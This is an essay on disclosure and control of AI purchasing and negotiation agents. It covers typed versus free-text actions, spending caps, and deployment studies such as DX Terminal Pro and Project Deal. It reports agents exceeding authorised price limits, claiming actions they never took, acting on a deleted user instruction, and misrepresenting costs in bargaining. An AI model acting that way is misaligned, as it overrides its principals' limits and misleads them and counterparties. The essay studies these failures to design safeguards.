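Cancelling an action usually means taking another action, which can also be late or fail. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time on a €1,500 budget. Both bookings succeed, so the trip is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, and the principal has paid €900 for a trip that won't happen.

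The agent could have avoided this by getting quotes for both before buying either. A hold that expires by itself would also have worked, if the airline offered one. Such problems are harder to avoid in negotiations, because an agent often can't learn how the other side will react to an offer without making it.

Cancelling an action also may not undo what other people did in response to it. By the time the agent withdraws its promise to buy forty drives, the supplier may have turned away another customer. The firm's records would show that the agent had reversed its action, but the supplier would still have lost a sale.

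None of the four MCP annotations covers cancellation. A `destructiveHint` set to false doesn't show whether the agent can undo an order, until when, or at what cost. An operator would have to declare these terms separately and state that a cancellation is final only once the supplier confirms it.

### When instructions conflict

The owner wants the drives by Friday, but only express delivery will arrive in time, and a standing instruction forbids it. The agent pays for express if the latest instruction takes priority, and the drives arrive on Monday if the standing one does. The agent could also ask which to follow, if someone answers before the courier's deadline.

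Whose instructions take precedence can depend on the subject as well as on rank. *Agentic Trading* describes teams of agents in which an analyst chooses the stocks and a risk manager can veto the size of a position. Similarly, the office manager could decide which drives to buy and the owner how much to spend. If the office manager then asked for a model that was over budget, the agent would know to follow the owner's limit.

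A hard limit settles a conflict with the prompt's limit only if the hard limit is stricter. If the prompt allows $3,000 an order and the purchasing software allows $2,000, the software rejects any order above $2,000. If the prompt allows only $1,000, the software will still accept an order for $1,500, and the agent will have broken its instructions without triggering any check.

A server can also refuse an action that the user has approved in the host, because it has no access to that approval. Yao and colleagues considered a rule under which every destructive tool would refuse to run unless the server itself had received a person's approval. Under that rule, this conflict would occur in 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts.

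Software can detect conflicts fairly easily when both instructions are typed values, such as two spending limits. It may miss a conflict between a setting and a strategy that the owner has written in prose.

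## Actions expressed in natural language

A limit on orders covers only what the agent sends through the order tool. The purchasing agent also writes to suppliers, and a sentence in an email can have much the same effect as an order. Disclosure works well for trading messages largely because a fixed protocol has four features:

1. The possible messages are finite, and the venue has listed them.
2. Each message has one agreed meaning.
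3. Fixed rules determine what happens to each message.
4. Software can check a message against limits before it takes effect.

### How far free text meets these premises

No operator could list every possible email, because emails have no fixed fields, not because there are so many of them. Cboe accepts any quantity from 1 to 999,999 shares, so a trader can send it millions of different orders, but they all differ in the same few fields. In an email, "Put us down for forty", "forty works for us" and "same as last month, but double it" could all describe one purchase.

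Actions expressed in natural language often have no single agreed meaning. When two agents haggle in free text, a price might be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market, as Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. An observer then can't reliably determine who gained what, or even whether the two agreed. Terms in fixed protocols can also mislead, since Cboe treats a "good till cancelled" order as a day order, but a trader can look that up, whereas no published specification defines a phrase like "we'll take".

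Agents also misunderstand each other. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents exchanged up to five messages each about a shared pool of resources. Each agent then submitted a typed purchase, and if the two purchases together exceeded the supply, both agents got nothing. This happened in 15.7% of 2,880 rounds, and in 6.9% of the rounds where both agents could have had everything they wanted. All three models could find the best allocation when they worked alone with full information, so the failures arose in the conversation. Among other problems, agents lost track of commitments they had made a few messages earlier.

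No fixed rule can predict the outcome of an agent's email to a supplier, because it depends on what the supplier does next. The agent's own part is more predictable. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. As soon as the chatbot makes such a promise, software can check whether it has the tools to keep it and whether anything will start it again.

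Software can check messages before they are sent, but less reliably than it can check whether an order exceeds a $2,000 limit. Mail software can hold an email until a person or another model has read it, but the reader has to interpret the text, and a model that does this makes mistakes. Tang and colleagues built a checker for impossible promises and false claims and compared it with human annotators. It caught 92% of the failures the annotators found, but 31% of its alarms were false. Half of that sample came from replies in which the checker had already found a promise or a false claim, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use.

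### "We'll take 40 at that price if you ship Friday"

Suppose a supplier quoted an agent $133 a drive for cartons of 20 on Tuesday and $140 for single drives on Wednesday. The agent replies, "We'll take 40 at that price if you ship Friday."

"That price" could be either quote, and "40" could be drives or cartons. Forty drives cost $5,320 or $5,600, while forty cartons cost $106,400. "Ship Friday" might mean that the drives leave the warehouse on Friday or arrive by then. "We'll take" could accept the quote, make a new conditional offer, or express interest before the firm sends a proper order. The condition makes things worse because the supplier can meet it by shipping the drives without replying, so the owner might not learn of the purchase until the delivery arrives.

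The $2,000 cap doesn't cover the email, and the month's running total doesn't change. If the agent then tries to place the order properly, the software rejects it, and the agent has promised something it can't deliver.

To prevent this, a declaration would have had to tell the owner something like: "The $2,000 limit applies only to orders placed through `place_order`. The agent can also email any supplier, and nobody reads the emails before they are sent. An email could lead a supplier to ship goods of any value." The owner might then have changed the set-up.

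The supplier needed a different notice: "Every order from us has a purchase order number. An email from our agent is not an order, even if it reads like one." The notice would have to arrive before the supplier acted, so the mail software should probably add it to every message. Regardless of the notice's legal effect, the supplier would have known to wait for a number.

The two declarations rely on separating talk from orders and on describing what an email can cause, rather than on listing the sentences the agent might write. Where neither method is enough, an operator can also test how often the agent oversteps and publish the result.

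### Binding only typed actions

The approach closest to trading practice makes only typed actions binding. Bergemann and colleagues built a bargaining simulator this way. An agent proposes a price with `make_offer`, accepts or rejects the other side's price with `respond_to_offer`, and writes anything else with `send_message`. Other tools let it look up past market prices, wait for the other side or end the talks. A deal exists only when one side accepts an offer through the tool, so an agent that writes "I could live with $90" in a message has not made an offer.

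Under such a scheme, the sentence about forty drives would not place an order. To buy them, the agent would have to send a typed offer with a quantity, a unit, a price and a shipping date, and the purchasing software would check the offer against the cap.

Agents also traded real goods in Anthropic's *Project Deal*. Employees' agents haggled in Slack channels, then drew up and confirmed each deal in a separate step before the participants met to swap the items. No person approved deals during the run, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

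Typed actions remove the ambiguity but don't enforce a limit by themselves. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, each agent's prompt stated its highest or lowest acceptable price. Five models from 2025 or earlier negotiated 15,000 times. When a price existed that suited both sides, each model broke its limit less than 1% of the time. When no such price existed, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 as the buyer. Software could have blocked all of these sales by comparing the sale price with the seller's minimum.

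Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a similar weakness in negotiations over quantity and total payment. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagship models. They conclude that the weaker models need an automatic check on profit.

A typed offer may still contain free text. The `make_offer` tool has a field for a side offer, and the prompt encourages agents to explore bonuses and bundles. If the purchasing agent could add "plus first refusal on next year's stock" in such a field, the supplier would again have to guess what the firm meant.

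Someone also has to make the typed action binding. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 agents with free messages and typed trades, and they describe promises in natural language as "cheap and unverifiable". But an agent could also respond to a typed offer by taking the goods and delivering nothing. One remedy they tested was a contract that the simulation enforced once both agents had signed it, with a penalty of twice the value of one traded unit. In ordinary purchasing, payment systems, courts or a marketplace operator would have to enforce the contract.

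The most serious objection is that talk affects people even when it binds nobody. Economists call this cheap talk, and *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that it can influence outcomes even among perfectly rational agents. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share of the gains as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the more capable Gemini models' results moved in the sellers' favour. The words had therefore affected how the gains were divided, even though only the offers were binding. Likewise, a supplier who reads "we'll take 40" may set the drives aside despite the notice at the bottom.

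An operator could respond by blocking messages, but that would reduce joint performance. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins' game, pairs with strongly conflicting goals achieved 63.2% of the best joint reward when they could exchange messages and 18.0% when they couldn't.

A better response is to tie the message to the typed action. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) simulates a negotiator with software that fixes the action and price before a model writes the accompanying message. The prompt tells the model to repeat the exact price, keep the same action and add no new information. The model could disobey, but software could at least compare the price in the message with the price in the offer. The purchasing agent's mail software could hold any email that contains a price or quantity unless it matches an offer the purchasing software has already passed. A supplier could still read too much into a friendly sentence,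 but probably not enough to cause a misunderstanding over forty drives.

### Declaring effects instead of sentences

An operator can also leave the agent's messages as they are and declare what they can cause. A short declaration can cover many possible emails. For the purchasing agent, it might read: "The agent's emails can lead a supplier to reserve or ship goods of any value. They can reveal anything in our purchasing records. The agent can also use them to promise later action in the firm's name, including action it cannot take."

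Tang and colleagues offer a way to make the last of these statements more precise. They identify three reasons why an agent may be unable to keep a promise:

- It has no tool for the job, as when an agent without a phone promises to call on Friday.
- It won't be running at the right time, as when it promises to confirm at nine tomorrow but nothing will start it then.
- The promise depends on somebody else, such as a warehouse manager to whom the agent can't assign work.

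The operator can declare whether the agent can act after it finishes a reply, schedule later actions, remember earlier conversations, and assign tasks to people. All four facts come from the configuration, so the operator doesn't have to predict what the model will write.

The study's benchmark has 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Without tools or any information about when they would run, four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most of these failures were impossible promises, but in 8.7% of all replies the model claimed to have already done something it hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, although it also graded the replies. The study excludes text that an agent drafts on a user's behalf, such as an email, so these rates don't apply to the purchasing agent's messages.

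It also tested what happens when the operator gives the facts to the agent itself. The figures below are changes in percentage points for the four small models.

| What the operator added | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduling tool | Needless refusals, with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts about what the agent can do between messages | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructions on what to promise and which tool to call | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
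| A checker that has the model rewrite failed replies | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The plain facts helped only when the agent had no tools. When it had a scheduling tool, the facts didn't make it use the tool more reliably. The checker did best overall, which is another reason to prefer a check outside the model, even an imperfect one.

A critic could fairly say that a declaration of effects is too broad to be useful. Any agent with an email account could lead a supplier to ship goods of any value, so declaring this doesn't help the supplier tell a careful firm from a careless one. The effects also depend on the email's reader, whom the operator doesn't control.

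I think a broad declaration is useful to the operator because it shows where nothing limits the agent. The operator can then change the system until a narrower declaration is true. For example, if the mail software delivers only to three approved suppliers and holds any message with a price or quantity for the owner, the operator can declare those limits, which gives suppliers useful information. But the check has to work as described. A filter that checks only for digits would miss "we'll take forty".

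### Declaring measured rates of adherence

Some instructions, such as "don't let a supplier think we've agreed when we haven't", can't be written as software checks. For these, an operator can test the agent and declare the result, along with the model, the prompt and the test conditions. A declaration might read: "We ran 300 simulated negotiations with this model version and version 12 of our prompt. In half of them, the supplier pressed for a larger order. The agent never agreed by email to spend more than $2,000."

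Even a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate close to 1%. An agent that overstepped in 1% of negotiations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. At that rate, a firm with 400 negotiations a month would have about four unauthorised promises a month. The rate also doesn't measure the size of the promises, so one of the four could be for forty cartons.

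A bigger problem is that the rate may depend more on the test than on the agent. When no mutually acceptable price existed, GPT-4.1 as a seller broke its limit in 2.3% of negotiations on average across five opponents, but in 11.5% against o3. Publishing the average would have badly misled anybody whose customers used o3. Similarly, the small models in Tang and colleagues' study failed on 82% of requests to remember something and 18.8% of requests to monitor something, so their overall failure rate depends on the mix of requests.

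The operator can reduce this problem by giving results for each condition, including the one with the worst opponent. Users would still meet conditions that nobody tested, so a measured rate is useful evidence about an instruction but a poor substitute for a hard limit on money.

### DX Terminal Pro

A large experiment with real money shows how closely such a test has to match the system in use. In DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 users each funded a vault, a blockchain account from which an agent could trade. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports about 300,000 actions recorded on the blockchain and $20 million of trading over 21 days.

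The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies named after jokes or trends, and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade. Roughly every five minutes, the same model evaluated each vault and had to buy, sell or record an observation instead of trading. Users couldn't choose individual trades, but they set five sliders, including ones for trading activity and risk, and could write strategies in their own words.

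Software outside the model enforced the settings that limited the share of available money used in each trade, the gap between the expected and actual price, and the tokens an agent could trade. The agent's credentials let it swap tokens but not withdraw funds or change the user's settings. The sliders and written strategies reached the model only as part of its prompt. A user therefore had two settings for trade size, a slider that guided the model and a maximum that software enforced. A declaration that listed both under "trade size" would hide the fact that software enforced only the maximum.

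The developers revised the prompt 24 times before launch, partly by replaying 3,000 recorded situations with different versions. Another model labelled the agents' written reasoning. In an early version, 57% of sell decisions cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A". After the developers removed wording that sounded like law, explained that earlier decisions weren't precedents, and told the model not to invent rules, the share fell to 3%.

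The position of a sentence in the prompt also mattered. Agents cited fees in 3% of their reasoning when "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74% after the developers moved it to the first. Fees had driven 32.5% of decisions not to trade, but that share fell below 10% after the developers put the fee next to the much larger price moves typical of these tokens. A declaration that "the prompt informs the agent of trading fees" would have been true of every version, so it would not have disclosed these differences.

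The model also misread numerical limits. The developers gave each level of the trading-activity slider a suggested minimum share of turns without a trade. The model treated these minimums as targets, and agents at the highest activity level ended up trading less often than those at the middle level. Some agents took "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold 33% and kept trading to get back to it. A purchasing agent might likewise take "up to $2,000" as an instruction to spend $2,000, which is a reason to leave the figure out of the prompt if software already enforces the limit.

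These results show that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model writes about its reasons, and sometimes what it does, but they are less reliable as a forecast of live behavior. According to the developers' later paper, invented rules appeared in 13.3% of trades early in the live run and 6.1% by the end, and in 41% to 54% of decisions not to trade. The 3% figure covers only sell decisions, so it isn't directly comparable with these rates, but an operator who had declared "3%" before launch would have understated the problem to users.

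### When settings and written strategies conflict

The later paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), compares DX Terminal Pro with DXAP, a second system from the same developers. It covers 500 to 599 agents that users created on DXAP between June and August 2026. These agents traded perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no expiry date, and could use leverage to take positions several times larger than the money behind them.

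Both systems had the same five sliders and accepted written strategies, but they resolved conflicts between the two in opposite ways. In DX Terminal Pro, agents at the lowest activity setting traded in 1.51% of turns. Insistent written instructions raised this only to 3.95%, so the slider still limited trading. On DXAP, written strategies routinely overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more often than their settings implied.

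DX Terminal Pro's prompt also stated an order of precedence: hard constraints, then high-priority strategies that called for a trade, then medium-priority strategies, then the sliders. Someone who read only the prompt would probably have expected written instructions to override the slider more often than they did. For soft limits, an operator should therefore declare both the order of precedence in the prompt and the one observed in tests.

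Risk settings had a clearer effect. On DXAP, each step up the five-point risk slider went with an increase in leverage of 0.425 times the stake, or about 1.7 times the stake between the lowest and highest settings. When a user named a level of leverage in writing, the agent's leverage tracked it closely. But agents did not adjust leverage for volatility, and the median was five times the stake in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. At that level, a 20% price move against the position wipes out the whole stake.

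The developers also tried having the model calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation, the point at which the exchange closes a losing position. Agents did this in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same sizes as when they didn't. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of positions with the statement and 1.2% of those without it. The developers think agents made the statement mainly when they were already trading aggressively, so it probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. But since stating the risk didn't restrain the agents, a purchasing agent that writes "this would use 90% of the monthly budget" may also go ahead with the purchase.

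Even deleting an instruction didn't always remove its influence. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and cited that strategy three weeks later. Operators of agents with memory should declare when a withdrawn instruction stops having effect, and test whether it does.

The developers identify one clean causal result in this second paper. DXAP's agents saw a list of the three tokens that had risen most, and they chose the third token 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't listed. The two tokens were in similar market conditions. What an agent sees is therefore part of its interface. If the purchasing software displays only three suppliers, the owner should know how the software picks them.

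Most of the other findings from live trading are observational, including the effects of the sliders and the conflicts between settings and text. For example, 41% of the 87 DX Terminal Pro users who never used the chat but actively set sliders and strategies made a profit, compared with 16.2% of all vaults, but these users may simply have been more careful. The strongest causal evidence in the earlier paper comes from the replays before launch.

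The same group built both systems, ran them and analysed the results, mostly from its own logs. The group reports DXAP's losses and its own retraction of three earlier claims, which makes the account more credible, but nobody outside the group has confirmed the main figures. DXAP's agents also made mostly simulated trades, which had no price slippage, and the simulation liquidated losing positions later than the real exchange would have.

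### What carries over from trading standards

The trading standards divide according to how much they depend on typed messages.

| Trading standard | Does it transfer? | For an agent that writes free text |
|---|---|---|
| Published fields, units and permitted values | Unchanged, for typed actions | Covers `place_order` but not the body of an email |
| Caps on value and message rate, checked in advance | Unchanged, for typed actions | Software can count emails but not the dollars they promise |
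| A statement of whether everyone gets the same terms | Unchanged | Applies to any supplier the agent treats differently |
| Advance notice of material changes | Needs altering | Must also cover the model, the prompt and what the agent sees |
| Published rules of priority | Needs altering | Must include how the agent resolves conflicts in tests |
| Disclosure of "last look" | Needs altering | Must state which later step turns talk into a deal |
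| Tests against the live system | Needs altering | Must repeat each case many times and report a failure rate |
| A complete list of valid messages, each with one meaning | No counterpart | The operator can declare effects instead |
| Automatic rejection of invalid messages | No counterpart | A person or an imperfect checker has to read the text |

The rows marked unchanged matter more than they may seem, because the operator decides how much of the agent's work goes through typed actions. Each kind of commitment the firm moves from email to a typed form gets the full protection of a trading standard. Bulk orders would be a sensible place to start, since the supplier already has to know the part, quantity, price and date.

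Trading standards offer no model for reporting measured rates of adherence to instructions. An exchange doesn't publish how often its matching engine follows its priority rules, because any departure is a fault to fix. An operator whose agent works partly from written instructions has to expect some departures and report how many it found.

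## What to tell operators and what to tell counterparties

An operator needs nearly every fact about its agent's action interface because it has to configure the agent and answer for the agent's actions. Deciding what a supplier should know is harder. If a supplier asks whether the purchasing agent can cancel an order that is already packed, the buying firm loses little by answering. Telling the supplier that the agent may pay up to $1,000 for a server could cost the firm hundreds of dollars.

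### Why silence might be bad news

The case for telling counterparties everything comes from the economics of product quality. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can make any true statement about the number. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

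The same reasoning could apply to purchasing agents. Suppose four firms have agents that cancel 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of their orders, and a supplier asks for a larger deposit when it expects more cancellations. If no firm discloses its rate, the supplier expects the average, 15%. The firms at 0% and 10% can then get a smaller deposit by disclosing. That leaves the firms at 20% and 30%, so the supplier expects 25% from a silent firm, and the firm at 20% discloses too. The supplier can then infer that the only silent firm is the one at 30%.

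The argument has five premises:

1. The firm knows the fact, and the supplier knows that it does.
2. The firm can leave things out but can't lie, because somebody can check its statements afterwards at almost no cost.
3. Disclosure costs the firm nothing.
4. The firm always gains when the supplier believes a more favourable answer.
5. The supplier assumes the worst that a statement, or silence, allows.

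If all five hold, a law requiring disclosure would add little to a law against lying. This is true even for a monopolist whose customers never come back, which Grossman chose as the case where a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. Milgrom reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) about a salesman who chooses which data to show a buyer.

Purchasing agents often don't meet these conditions. The owner of a small firm may not know whether software enforces the $2,000 cap, and the supplier can't tell whether the owner is hiding the answer or doesn't have one. Firms with bad news can then stay silent and look the same as firms with no news. Milgrom's model rules this out by assuming that the buyer can detect any withholding.

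Disclosures can also be difficult to check. A supplier can count an agent's cancellations but can't see its spending cap, and proving that the cap is real is a separate problem.

People may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many recipients weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

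A supplier who hasn't considered whether an agent can cancel won't notice if nobody tells them. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist with some customers who don't know that its product might have a drawback. The more such customers there are, the less likely the monopolist is to disclose the drawback.

A standard form would help with both problems. If the form has a field for cancellation terms, a supplier who sees it blank at least knows to ask about them.

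### The value of a private price limit

The fourth premise, that the firm always gains when the supplier believes a more favourable answer, does not hold for spending limits. A high limit reassures a supplier who is deciding whether to reserve stock, but the supplier also learns how much it can charge.

Suppose a refurbished server costs the supplier $400 to provide and is worth $1,000 to the firm, whose agent may pay up to that amount. If both sides know both figures and split the gain equally, the price is ($400 + $1,000) / 2 = $700, and each side gains $300.

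Now suppose the firm convinces the supplier that its agent can't pay more than $600. An equal split between $400 and $600 gives a price of $500, so the firm gains $500 and the supplier gains $100. But the firm loses every deal in which the supplier's cost is above $600. If the cost were $650, the two sides would miss a deal worth a combined $350.

The firm usually has to choose its cap before it knows the supplier's cost. If that cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $400 to $1,000, the averages are as follows, counting a missed deal as a gain of zero.

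| Cap the supplier believes | Chance of a deal | Average price if there is a deal | Firm's average gain | Supplier's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | $850 | $150 | $150 |
| $800 | 67% | $700 | $200 | $67 |
| $600 | 33% | $550 | $150 | $17 |

The $600 cap is no better for the firm than the true figure, because the lost deals cancel out the lower prices. The best cap under these assumptions is $800. The general formula is (2V + a) / 3, where V is what the item is worth to the firm and a is the supplier's lowest possible cost. The firm's extra gain comes at the supplier's expense, and their combined gain shrinks from $300 to $267.

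Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how bargainers can gain by limiting their own choices. One way is to send an agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, as long as the other side can see this. An AI agent with a hard limit fits this description. But if the owner can raise the limit with one phone call, the supplier will wait for the call. Both sides may also commit themselves. If the supplier's agent can't accept less than $650 and the firm's agent can't pay more than $600, they lose a deal worth $600 in total.

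Fershtman and Kalai's *Unobserved Delegation* (1997) considers bargaining through an agent whose instructions the other side can't observe. In a one-off deal, a supplier can't respond to a price cap it doesn't know about. If the supplier was going to insist on $700 anyway, a secret $600 cap only loses the deal. Suppliers might learn about the cap over many deals, but an operator who intends to keep it secret should normally set it to limit losses, not to get better prices.

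If firms could easily prove their spending caps, those with low caps would do so to get lower prices, and suppliers would learn to treat silence as a sign of a high cap. Firms can keep their caps private today partly because suppliers have little reason to believe any cap they announce.

### Announcing the size of an order

A buyer also has to decide whether to reveal how much it wants, and research on financial markets gives reasons for both choices. Admati and Pfleiderer's *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991) models traders who announce the size of their orders in advance and who trade for reasons other than special knowledge of an asset's value, such as needing cash. The announcement reassures others that the order isn't based on hidden information, and it gives potential counterparties time to prepare. In the model, this typically lowers the announcers' trading costs,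 but the effect on everyone else is ambiguous.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005) describes a trader who is forced to sell. Other traders who know about the forced sale also sell, then buy back after the price has fallen too far. For example, if a fund must sell a large holding that trades at $50, its rivals might sell first and push the price to $45. The fund then has to sell at about $45, and the rivals buy back what they sold.

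Both papers are about assets that people can resell, so they apply to computer parts only by analogy, but the difference between them seems useful. If the firm needs 400 drives by March and tells six suppliers in January, the suppliers can arrange stock and compete for the order. If the firm's file server has failed and it needs the drives by Friday, the only supplier with stock has a good reason to raise its price. The firm can therefore announce a quantity when it has time and several suppliers. It has to give a delivery date, but it should not disclose the cost of missing that date.

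### An experiment on what agents should know about each other

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents' knowledge of each other's values affects their deals. It opens with a buyer much like the one in the server example, who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs to know the higher figure, but the seller's agent could use it to demand more.

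The study tested ten models in three kinds of market, mostly with copies of the same model on every side. All the agents had instructions to maximise their own gains. The study kept the rules the same and changed what each agent knew.

| Market | Least information | Coarse information adds | Full information adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents trading two goods | Its own values | Which good the other agent prefers | The other agent's exact values |
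| A buyer and a seller bargaining over one item | Its own value or cost | That a price exists at which both would gain | The other side's exact value or cost |
| An auction with three buyers and three sellers | Its own value or cost | The ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Everyone's exact values and costs |

For trade and auctions, the score is the share of the largest possible total gain that the agents achieved. In bargaining, every deal on a given item creates the same total gain, so the score measures how evenly the price p divides it:

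4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

Here v is the buyer's value and c is the seller's cost. An equal split scores 1 and a failure to agree scores 0. In the server example, a price of $700 would score 1 and a price of $500 would score 0.56.

Going from coarse to full information helped some models and hurt others, and the same model could be helped in one market and hurt in another. These are the results for five of the ten models.

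| Model | Trade | Bargaining (six messages) | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | Fell |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | Rose | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | Rose | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

Across all ten models, full information raised the bargaining score for seven and lowered the auction score for nine.

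In the auction, each participant names one price without seeing anyone else's, and a pair trades only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price. Suppose both sides know that the server costs the seller $400 and is worth $1,000 to the buyer. The buyer might bid $450, just above the seller's cost, while the seller asks $950, just below the server's value to the buyer. They don't trade, and together they miss out on a $600 gain. In the study, the auction almost always paired the right buyers with the right sellers, so nearly all the losses came from incompatible prices.

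In the trading market, exact values led several models to make more counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered the total. In markets where the second agent had more room to make such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, but the first agent's fell by 22.5.

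In bargaining, full information could produce more deals but less even ones. With four messages, it raised the agreement rate of GPT-5.1's agents from 70% to 93.3% but lowered the average score of their deals from 0.84 to 0.24. The effect of knowing the other side's figure depended heavily on who made the offer. With two messages, one side names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. When GPT-5.1 sellers with full information named the price, they took 97.3% of the gain, which would mean a price of about $984 for the server. When the buyer named it, the sellers got 0.4%, or a price of about $402.

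In the closest test to telling only the supplier about the buyer's ceiling, only the seller received exact figures. With two messages and the seller making the offer, sellers gained more with exact figures than with coarse information for all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, exact figures gave sellers no advantage over coarse information for nine of the ten.

Exact information was more useful in more complex trades. With ten goods to trade instead of two, full information raised total gains for nine models and barely changed them for GPT-6 Sol. If the firm and a supplier are negotiating over delivery, warranty, quantity and support together, revealing more about what they want may help both sides.

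Keeping values private also has drawbacks. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost. It later rejected 26 on the same grounds, so both sides missed a profitable deal.

Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator. It received the agents' values, proposed a trade that would maximise the total gain, and let each agent privately accept or reject it. With full information, all four models tested as mediators came close to the maximum, whereas direct negotiation worked better with coarse information. A marketplace could do this for the server by taking the $400 and $1,000 figures in confidence and proposing $700. But the researchers gave their mediator the true values, and a real buyer might report $800 instead of $1,000.

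The results come from simple markets with known values, and all the models ran at a low reasoning setting. The confidence intervals cover differences between markets but not between repeated runs. The main scores measure the total gain or how evenly the agents divided it, while a firm deciding what to disclose will care mostly about its own share.

### When a limit reveals a valuation

The experiment varied what agents knew about values and costs. It didn't test the effect of telling them about each other's action limits, such as a spending cap, an approval step or a list of tools, so its results apply to a limit only if that limit reveals what something is worth to the principal.

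A spending limit such as "up to $1,000 for this server" reveals exactly the most the firm would pay if the owner chose the figure because the server is worth $1,000 to the firm. A price tolerance reveals nearly as much. If a supplier knows that the agent may accept a $140 quote plus 3%, it can charge $144.20.

A supplier learns much less from a general cap. The $2,000 limit covers every part the firm buys, so a supplier can't infer from it whether the firm would pay $840 or $930 for six drives. The cap matters more for purchases near the limit, because a supplier who was about to quote $1,900 for a workstation might quote $1,995 instead. Suppliers can usually infer almost nothing about what an item is worth to the firm from information about purchase order numbers, approval times and cancellation.

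The agent can tell a counterparty that an offer exceeds its spending limit without revealing the limit. If a supplier quotes $2,300 for a workstation, the agent can reply that the quote is above what it can order and that a person would have to take over. This avoids a pointless negotiation and doesn't give the supplier a figure to aim for.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal used real goods and money, though it mainly compared stronger agents with weaker ones. In December 2025, 69 employees each got a $100 budget and a Claude agent, which learned from an interview of under ten minutes what they wanted to buy and sell. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

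One buyer's agent advertised for a bike and disclosed that it had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair, and they settled on $65. The seller's agent didn't try to get the full $100, but the agents represented colleagues in a friendly market. We also can't tell from one deal whether the price would have been lower if the buyer's agent hadn't disclosed its limit.

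Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market in parallel to compare models. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. These estimates might overstate the effect of the model if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

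People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 was fairest, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices.

An operator therefore needs to know how its model performs against stronger opponents, because user satisfaction is poor evidence that the model bargains well. The operator should be more careful about telling counterparties which model it uses. Project Deal did not test whether agents bargain harder against an opponent they know to be weak, but a seller would have an obvious reason to try.

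### Whether anyone would read it

Even a well-chosen disclosure is useless if nobody reads it. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue against compulsory disclosure on the grounds that people mostly ignore the disclosures that laws require, struggle to understand the ones they do read, and face far too many of them. A parts supplier with fifty customers is unlikely to study fifty descriptions of their purchasing agents.

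A shorter disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If the firm had room for only two facts at the bottom of each email, it might mention its prompt payments and its named contact, but not that its agent can cancel without notice. A standard form should therefore specify which facts come first.

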